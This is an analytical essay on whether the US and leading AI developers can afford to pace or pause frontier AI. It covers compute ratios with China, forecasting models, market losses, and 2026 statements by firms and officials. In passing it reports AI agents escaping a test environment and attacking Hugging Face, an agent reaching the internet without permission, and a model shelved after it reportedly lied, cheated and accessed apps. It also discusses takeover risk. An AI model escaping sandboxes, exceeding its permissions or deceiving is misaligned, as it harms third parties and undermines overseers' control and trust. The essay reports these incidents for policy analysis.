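In response to the fear of being overtaken, the AI Futures Project argues that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Keeping that option makes the usable pause shorter than a year. If the US needed three months to notice the danger and train a new model, it would have to resume after nine months, when a follower progressing at a steady rate would be only 1.5 months behind.

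It is unclear how much of its lead the leader would regain after that. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so the leader has permanently lost the time it spent paused. In the other, the leader jumps to where it would have been without the pause. In the nine-month example, the first leaves a lead of 1.5 months and the second a lead of 10.5 months, because the follower had been moving at half speed. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere in between but doesn't know where. The jump is more plausible if the leader kept buying chips and testing methods on small models during the pause.

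To illustrate what the time could be worth, the AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed transition from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would take 1.5 years and carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful pacing that still kept the US ahead might reduce the risk to 40 percent. By the inequality for a single leader given earlier, a leader that believed those numbers should accept a pause that sacrificed up to 58 percent of the value of a safe future in which it kept its lead. A leader that put the two risks at 5 and 3 percent should accept a loss of only about 2 percent. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of the transition and the difficulty of alignment.

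### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the simulation behind the group's projections of smaller slowdowns. In the simulation, the capability of a developer's best AI model is determined by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency grows through research, which depends on the compute available for experiments, the people and AI models that write the code, and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them.

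The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI automates more and more coding until it can replace a project's entire coding staff, a milestone called Automated Coder. The modellers estimate when this happens by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, adjusting for changes in compute, labour and AI's own contribution to research. In the second, AI's research taste improves until AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research, a milestone called Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself and passes the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) milestone, where it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

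Faster coding helps less as the project runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until the developer gets more chips. The modellers based some parameters on data and chose the rest by intuition.

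In the model, a slowdown policy changes one of these inputs. A limit on research compute reduces the number of experiments, and a waiting period makes researchers work with older AI models. A delay to pretraining postpones the next large AI model but lets research continue.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives results for three measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed or adopted the day before. A waiting period here is the time between developing a more capable model and using it to improve later ones.

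| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | |

A waiting period can delay a milestone by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. The pretraining delay happens once, and the company can use research done in the meantime when the run starts. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the pretraining delay.

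The waiting-period results assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement throughout the transition. The results for the longer period also assume that the rule starts in January 2027, which Lifland calls generous. A rule that covered only major releases would probably have less effect, because a company could keep using each small improvement to make the next. The distributions around the medians are also wide.

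The delays may still be more reliable than the model's dates, because each delay is the difference between two versions of the same simulated future. The dates have moved by years. In December 2025, Lifland's median for full automation of coding was mid-2032, but by August 2026 the group members' medians ranged from 2027 to 2030.

If China's progress didn't slow, a five-month delay to TED-AI would cut a six-month US lead to one month, or turn a four-month lead into a one-month deficit. If China slowed half as much as the US, the lead would shrink by only 2.5 months. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If China again slowed half as much as the US, that delay would eliminate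 a six-month lead.

Larsen and Dean say that even a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up a more durable policy. Lifland agrees that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead, so he thinks it would probably require an agreement with China.

Other models produce different estimates of how much a compute limit would achieve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Under that assumption, halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Compute limits would then be powerful, and a shortage of chips would hold back followers too. But the model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

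METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat research taste as a separate skill. METR, which evaluates AI systems, warns that progress after full automation could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient.

### A compute advantage that outlasts a slowdown

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, October 2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is its AI compute, rather than its few months' lead in research. It puts the compute ratio at about nine to one and treats that as a lead of several years. A company that slows its research gives up some of its research lead but keeps its chips. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November, gives a similar ratio of roughly seven to one and a research lead of six to nine months. Astral Codex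 Ten gave ten to one in late 2025 and equated it to a lead of one to two years.

The ratio between individual companies is smaller. Parrack compares a leading American laboratory with a Chinese counterpart that has about 3.5 times less compute. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some work has to wait for earlier results, so 3.5 times the compute doesn't give 3.5 times the speed. Parrack's figure is about 1.9, which is what one gets if research speed grows with the square root of compute:

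$$3.5^{0.5} \approx 1.9.$$

With an exponent of 0.3 the advantage would be 1.5, and with 0.7 it would be 2.4.

If both laboratories had equally capable AI, the American one could match its rival's research speed with 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. With 57 percent, twice the rival's research compute, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow. By this argument, a leader can slow down and stay ahead if its normal speed is well above the follower's. During a full halt, the extra compute does nothing for research, and the leader regains its advantage only when it resumes.

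The measured lags seem to conflict with Parrack's assumption about compute, because followers have roughly kept pace with the frontier since 2023 despite having less of it. Followers may have kept up by copying the leaders, in which case their own research is slower than it looks. If instead compute matters less than Parrack assumes, an American laboratory that cut its research to 29 percent of its compute would fall behind.

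Parrack adds that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the US could run about nine times as many, in the economy and if necessary in the military. If China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, it has half a unit left for deployment. The US, with nine units, could match that research compute and have 8.5 units left, 17 times as much as China. If each of the three leading American laboratories matched China's total research compute, the ratio would be 15.

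These ratios measure chips rather than results. Astral Codex Ten points out that a somewhat weaker model built into factories and drones may be worth more than a better one that only answers questions. The ratios would also matter less if one side's model could do something the other side's models could not do at all, such as break into a well-defended network.

### Pooled compute and failed chip controls

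Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail. China might pool its compute when the US could not, export controls might fail while the US was slowing down, or the US might lose its lead by accident.

The AI Futures Project estimated in an earlier analysis that in 2024 the US had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. In its scenario, China pools 10 percent of the world total into one national project by 2027, while the largest American project has 15 to 20 percent. The American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, and by the square-root rule its research is 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Matching the Chinese project would take between half and two thirds of the American project's compute, instead of 29 percent.

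The US would still lead in that scenario, but it would have much less room to slow down. A company with the 5 to 10 percent share that the analysis gave OpenAI would have no advantage. The ratio of US to Chinese compute has since risen from five to one in that analysis to nine to one in Parrack's, so a Chinese pool would now be relatively smaller. American companies could also pool their compute. The objection therefore reverses Parrack's conclusion only if China pools nearly all its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

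Failed chip controls would do more damage. If a 9-to-1 American lead in national compute corresponds to a 3.5-to-1 lead between laboratories, and each country keeps dividing its chips among companies in the same way, the laboratories would have equal compute once the national ratio fell to about 2.6. At a ratio of 2, the Chinese laboratory would have more compute than its American counterpart.

China could catch up during a US slowdown if chip export controls lapse. Astral Codex Ten cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the compute that each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China if no chips were smuggled, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if advanced chips could be sold to China legally. The balance of total compute would change more slowly than these yearly additions, so a short slowdown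 would give China less opportunity to catch up than one lasting several years.

The US could slow AI development while keeping its export controls on chips to China, but it is uncertain whether it would. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers something in between more likely. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the US fails to close the loopholes in its controls and Chinese companies catch up with the frontier. In an earlier analysis, the AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if enforcement was mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it was strong. The US compute advantage could therefore easily outlast a one-year slowdown, but perhaps not a ten-year one.

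### When a few months could be decisive

If the US fell behind by accident, its compute might let it recover. A laboratory three months behind and moving 1.9 times as fast as its rival would catch up in a little over three months. But the factor of 1.9 applies only if both sides have equally capable AI to do research with, and a laboratory that had fallen behind would have less capable AI.

Recursive self-improvement could make this difference permanent. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who compares AI with the nuclear arms race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the US could have built more. With AI, Brose says, a lead may never be "recoverable", because the leader can use its better AI to build the next one.

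On Parrack's figures, Brose is right if the rival's better AI makes its research more than 1.9 times as productive, because that outweighs the American advantage in compute. If the multiple is 3, the rival's lead grows every month. If it is 1.5, the American laboratory still moves about 1.3 times as fast as the rival and eventually catches up.

The effect could be much larger than threefold. In an earlier analysis, the AI Futures Project estimated that if near-superintelligent AI multiplied the research workforce a thousandfold, progress would be 25 times faster, with compute as the main constraint. A developer that reached that point six months before its rival would make 12.5 years of progress at the normal rate in those six months.

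*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. It also argues that every month of lead would matter for safety, because a tight race discourages caution, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The likelihood of such an acceleration is disputed. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rapid progress towards automated AI research has empirical support, but that its effect on capabilities is less clear. In December 2025, after adjusting the model's results by judgement, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three. A six-month lead would cover more than half of a transition shorter than a year, but less than a sixth of one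 longer than three years, where it would be much less likely to be decisive.

The timing of a slowdown therefore matters as much as its length. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late in the intelligence explosion, when the risks are greatest and AI can help with safety research. But that is also when a rival would make the most progress during each month of delay. Slowing earlier puts less of the lead at risk, but the added time is less useful for safety research, and the leader may then be less able to slow down later.

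### How slowing could protect the lead

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take much of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithms. If American companies raced ahead with weak security, China might obtain superhuman AI immediately after they did. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing capabilities development while rushing to improve security could leave the US with a larger effective lead by then, even though its nominal lead would be smaller.

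Let $L$ be the lead if the US races, $c$ the months of it that slowing costs, and $p$ the probability that a rival steals the decisive model as soon as it exists, with a theft reducing the lead to zero. Slowing gives the larger expected lead if

$$(1-p_{\text{slow}})(L-c) > (1-p_{\text{race}})\,L.$$

Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, slowing down shortens it by two months, and theft would erase it. If slowing allows security improvements that reduce the chance of theft from 70 to 20 percent, the expected lead is 3.2 months, compared with 1.8 months from racing. If the chance falls only to 60 percent, slowing gives 1.6 months and racing is slightly better. Nobody has measured these probabilities. Parrack says frontier laboratories are not on track to keep out a state attacker and would probably need help, so the extra time would protect the lead only if they used it for security.

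Pacing might also prevent accidents that themselves slow development. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that its AI agents have broken into outside systems. Avoiding a two-month setback could offset a two-month delay from pacing. This works only if haste causes the setbacks, because a company that was slower but just as careless would lose time to both the delay and the setbacks.

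The security argument is weaker for an indefinite full halt, because the existing models would remain worth stealing. The argument also depends on how quickly companies can secure those models. If securing them took longer than the year China might need to catch up, the US would have to either resume development with its models still exposed or lose the lead it was trying to protect.

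## What a paused developer could lose in the market

A company that pauses keeps its chips but must keep paying for them with money from customers and investors, either of whom could move to a rival. How much it loses depends on how soon others can match its models and on what its customers pay for besides the models.

### How open weights make a commodity

Buyers treat a commodity, such as wheat of a given grade, as the same whoever sells it. Unlike a closed model, which customers can get only on its developer's terms, an open-weight model is close to a commodity. Any company with enough chips can run the weights and sell access, and since all these hosts offer the same model, they compete mainly on price, speed and reliability. If one host charges $6 for a job that costs it $4 in computing, another can win the customer by charging $5. The price stops falling near the cost of computing,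 or well above it if chips are so scarce that no host has room for more customers.

A closed developer can charge more only for what the open model lacks. Suppose hosts charge $2 for a programming job that an open model gets right 80 percent of the time, while a closed model gets it right 90 percent of the time. If each failure costs the customer $50, the closed model saves $5 per job on average, so the customer should be willing to pay up to $7. A fairly small gap in capability supports a price 3.5 times as high. If the open model improves to 85 percent, the closed developer can charge at most $4.50, and at 90 percent, at most $2.

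Leaders normally restore this premium by releasing a better model, which a paused leader can't do. It should also expect others to catch up. OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan that advanced capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" as techniques spread and competitors adapt.

Some customers would prefer an open model even at the same price. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that these customers can adapt the weights to their own work and keep sensitive data away from the developer. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

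Commoditization also hurts whoever trained the open model, because competition among hosts leaves little money for the next training run. AI Frontiers expects that only companies with a lucrative business elsewhere may be willing to give frontier models away, and perhaps only for a time. Nvidia is one such company. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were among 235 companies that signed a July 2026 letter supporting open weights, summarised in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). All three make money when more people run AI models, whoever trained them. Followers like these threaten a paused leader more than those that need to earn back the cost of training.

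### An illustrative margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The following example shows how it might change during a pause. All the numbers are assumptions, not any company's accounts:

- When the pause begins, the company earns $100 million a month and spends $40 million on serving its customers, so its gross margin is 60 percent.
- Once an open-weight follower reaches the company's level, hosts sell the same amount of use for $50 million, which is the serving cost plus a quarter.
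- Customers will pay the company $10 million more than that for its integration, support and reliability, so its revenue ends up at $60 million.
- Its prices fall in a straight line until the follower catches up and then stay constant.
- The amount of use and the cost of serving it do not change.

| Follower catches up after | Margin at 6 months | Margin at 12 months | Margin at 24 months | Gross profit over two years |
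|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 33% | 33% | $600 million |
| 12 months | 50% | 33% | 33% | $720 million |
| 24 months | 56% | 50% | 33% | $960 million |

Without any catch-up, the company would have made $1,440 million over the two years. Even if the follower takes the full 24 months to catch up, the company loses a third of its gross profit, because prices start to fall long before then.

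The sooner competitors catch up, the sooner the margin reaches its low point, but how low it goes depends on what customers will pay for besides capability. The margin ends at 20 percent if they will pay no more than the hosts charge, and at 50 percent if they will pay $30 million more.

The assumption of constant use is optimistic for a company that pauses alone. If closed rivals with newer models took 30 percent of its customers, its monthly gross profit at the final price would be $14 million instead of $20 million.

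### Growth with open models close behind

The leading developers' sales grew very quickly in 2026, although open-weight models were only months behind. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from $47 billion to over $65 billion by July. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The availability of a nearly equivalent open model evidently did not stop customers from spending more with the leaders.

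These leaders kept releasing better models, however, and their growth seems to depend heavily on how their newest models compare with rivals'. Mowshowitz considers 45 percent growth a disappointing quarter by Anthropic's standards and connects it with a period when its models did less well against competitors in practical use. Users disliked several Opus releases, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The slowdown may have been sharper than the quarterly figure suggests. A run rate of $65 billion is $5.4 billion a month, and Anthropic averaged $5.6 billion a month for the quarter, so most of the growth had apparently happened by July. The comparison is rough, because companies calculate run rates in different ways.

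Customers may also stay because switching is difficult. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months but argues that switching costs do not fade the same way. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had 54 percent of the enterprise coding market. Customers have built it into their systems for testing and releasing software and for complying with regulations, and PitchBook thinks that replacing the underlying model would not dislodge it. Open-weight models do not come with that integration or the support large customers expect.

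Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also reports signs of customer loyalty. The number of businesses spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic rose from 500 to over 1,000 between February and early April 2026. The increase is good evidence of demand but weak evidence of loyalty, because a customer that arrived in March had little time to leave by April.

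Customers also appear to be preparing to switch. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) also quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises customers to resist long contracts and consider using several models. A business that follows this advice can quickly move its work away from a paused developer. The extra $10 million in the example could therefore shrink during a long pause, even if customers would willingly pay it at the start.

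### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI twice interrupted its training in 2026 and then cancelled a release. These events are the closest thing to a natural experiment on what a leading developer loses by stopping.

The first interruption followed the discovery in July that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had also slowed work on Astra,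 an upcoming model, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The delay cannot have been long, since GPT-6 Astra came out in early September.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, after an agent without permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company would resume once it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system with more simulated attacks. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*,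 people had expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

The training pauses had no visible effect on sales at the time, but that is weak evidence about their full effect. Both began in the third quarter, when revenue rose by nearly half, which The Information attributes to demand for OpenAI's recent models and enterprise products. The second pause began in the quarter's last week, and *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, notes that it affected only internal research, so ChatGPT and the service for software developers ran as usual. A training pause should reduce sales later, when the delayed model would have been available.

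OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that this was about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations. Insiders blamed at least part of this on GPT-6.2's poor reception. But that model came out only in mid-November, so it cannot explain why sales were already flat in October, when the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra should have been on the market.

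If OpenAI had expected a run rate of $62.5 billion, the shortfall was about $1 billion a month. That is probably an upper limit on what the cancelled release had cost by then, because competition had also increased. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over GPT-6.2 for programming, and Google's new Neon model was gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Both models are closed. Open-weight models may also have taken some business, but reports of the slowdown emphasized closed rivals more.

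OpenAI has not published an estimate of the users, revenue or valuation it lost because of the pauses or the cancellation. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering both the amount and its target valuation, and suggests slower growth as one possible reason. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not isolate the effect of pausing, because Anthropic also slowed down. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

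OpenAI went two months without a successful new flagship model, and its revenue stopped growing but did not fall. This is consistent with existing customers being slow to leave. It is weak evidence about a pause of a year or more, which would give customers time to switch and followers time to reach GPT-6 Astra's level.

### Commitments that continue through a pause

If a paused developer's revenue stayed flat, its costs would still grow, because leading developers have committed to buy computing power years in advance on the expectation that sales will keep rising. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, as does Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That is about 12 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. In one of these deals, Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to The State of AI. If so, SpaceX alone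 would receive $3.75 billion a quarter, about twice Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter.

Fixed costs turn a moderate fall in prices into a loss. Suppose the company in the margin example also spends $49 million a month on research, staff and other costs that it cannot quickly reduce. It starts with an operating profit of $11 million a month, the same 11 percent margin that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic. An 11 percent fall in prices eliminates that profit, which happens after about seven weeks if the follower needs six months to catch up, and after six and a half months if it needs two years. When the follower catches up, the company is losing $29 million a month.

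Both leading companies have enough cash to survive a short pause. Anthropic had $131 billion before its stock market listing in November, which raised another $81 billion. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in 2026 and a source who put its cash balance at $130 billion. At that rate the money would last almost three years, or less if its computing bills grow and its sales do not.

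A long pause would be harder to finance, because investors are paying for growth. Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. According to Mowshowitz, the company tells investors that its core plan is to have AI improve itself and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A frontier pause would stop that work. If investors then valued the company at half as much, it would have to sell about twice as large a stake to raise the same amount.

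The effects would reach other companies too. The day after The Wall Street Journal's report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent and Nvidia's fell 8 percent. OpenAI was not the only cause, since Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so governments also have a financial reason to be wary of a pause.

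Shareholders may have less power to prevent a pause than these numbers suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company controlled by the founders also holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. Anthropic's leaders could therefore accept lower profits for safety, but they would still have to pay suppliers for computing power unless they could cancel, delay or resell it.

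### Selling the research compute

A pause would also free up some research compute, which developers could use to serve paying customers, as they might under Parrack's version of pacing.

Suppose $30 million of the example company's $49 million in other costs pays for research compute, and during a pause the company uses two thirds of that compute to serve customers instead. It can then serve 50% more usage at no extra cost. If customers buy all the added usage at the original price, monthly revenue rises to $150 million and operating profit rises from $11 million to $61 million. After the follower catches up and prices fall, monthly revenue is $90 million and the company earns a $1 million profit, compared with a $29 million loss if it had not moved the compute.

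That result depends on customers wanting 50 percent more, which is plausible while developers are short of capacity. Futurum Group says Anthropic needs the roughly ten gigawatts of new capacity in its agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom to sustain its current growth, and Mowshowitz expects it to need still more. But demand could weaken as the paused company's models age. The company might also want the chips for safety research, which is often the purpose of a pause and brings in no revenue. Closer supervision also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs roughly 20 percent as much inference compute as the work it monitors.

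A paused company could also improve its products without training a more capable model. *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Guthmann, 2026) lists options including limited fine-tuning, better software around the model, new ways of organising work and more efficient data centres. Guthmann adds that there is little good analysis of how much growth would remain. Willison reports that OpenAI used its Sol model to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent. In the margin example, a saving of that size would raise the final gross margin from 33 to 47 percent if hosts of open models did not find similar savings and lower their prices.

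Chips freed by a pause help a developer less if several leaders pause together. Each would have more computing power to sell, so prices would fall sooner, and hosts could rent some of the spare chips to run open-weight models. A company that paused alone would have less of this problem, but its ageing model would have to compete with newer ones from closed rivals.

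## What leading developers and governments have said and done

Several leading developers said in 2026 that AI development should slow down, and most of them gave competition as the reason not to slow down alone. These statements are weak evidence of their motives, because a company that feared being overtaken and one that wanted to keep growing could both make them. The developers' actions are better evidence, especially where restraint put them at a disadvantage or where they treated some rivals differently from others.

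### A request for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their stated reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

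The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. By September the total was nearly 1,400, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

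Signing required little of the companies, since the letter asked for tools and not for a slowdown. The signatures are better evidence of what their staff believed. In a copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so they got no public credit for being responsible. Some signatories also gave the catch-up argument in their own words. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival therefore depended on coordination. Gao's colleague Dean Ball thought an agreement between the US and China would be enough to start with.

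### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Amodei supported a slowdown now because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

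The essay proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

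Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors, but the other two steps require partners. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

That promise limits how long a slowdown can last. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Amodei wrote in the September essay that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but he later wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size would not provide all the time he wants, so the rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. This helps explain why, in the September essay, he also asks Washington to stop selling China advanced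 chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres.

### The November essay and Anthropic's own measures

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and Amodei believes it can be built safely. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Fear of China is therefore only part of the case against a pause, since the other two reasons would remain even if Beijing agreed to a verified halt.

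Amodei also outlined a law to slow development. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let government agencies block the training of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. It would also impose the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Lifland modelled.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the waiting period, 14 days, as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the delay, but far from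 all of it.

### Altman, Musk, Google and Nvidia

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt to new capabilities, Axios reported. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* adds that leaders at Google agreed within 24 hours. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma.

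Such agreement commits companies to little until someone defines what it requires. Three days after the essay, Leicht noted that the rest of the industry had barely engaged with its details. The companies had not settled whether pacing should limit a model's capabilities, the computing power used for research, or something else. Mowshowitz also found that employees of SpaceX, which owns Musk's laboratory xAI, were conspicuously missing from the July letter, which is odd given Musk's support.

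According to The AI Daily Brief, Nvidia and Microsoft led the July letter in support of open weights, which OpenAI joined after a short delay and Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia sells chips to both leading and trailing developers, so a narrower gap between them would do it little harm, but it would lose sales if everyone trained less.

### Washington

American officials make the catch-up argument more bluntly than the companies do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government regulated AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI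 Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, saying "we will lose our edge to China".

In the same remarks, reported in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Johnson said companies should slow down if they want to. But a voluntary slowdown would shrink the US lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Someone worried only about China would object to both, so Johnson's position probably also reflects a dislike of regulation.

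*Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distill closed American models, and urged American developers to produce more open ones. Publishing weights would give Chinese developers more than distillation does, so his position suggests that he sees leading as having the world build on American models rather than keeping Chinese developers as far behind as possible.

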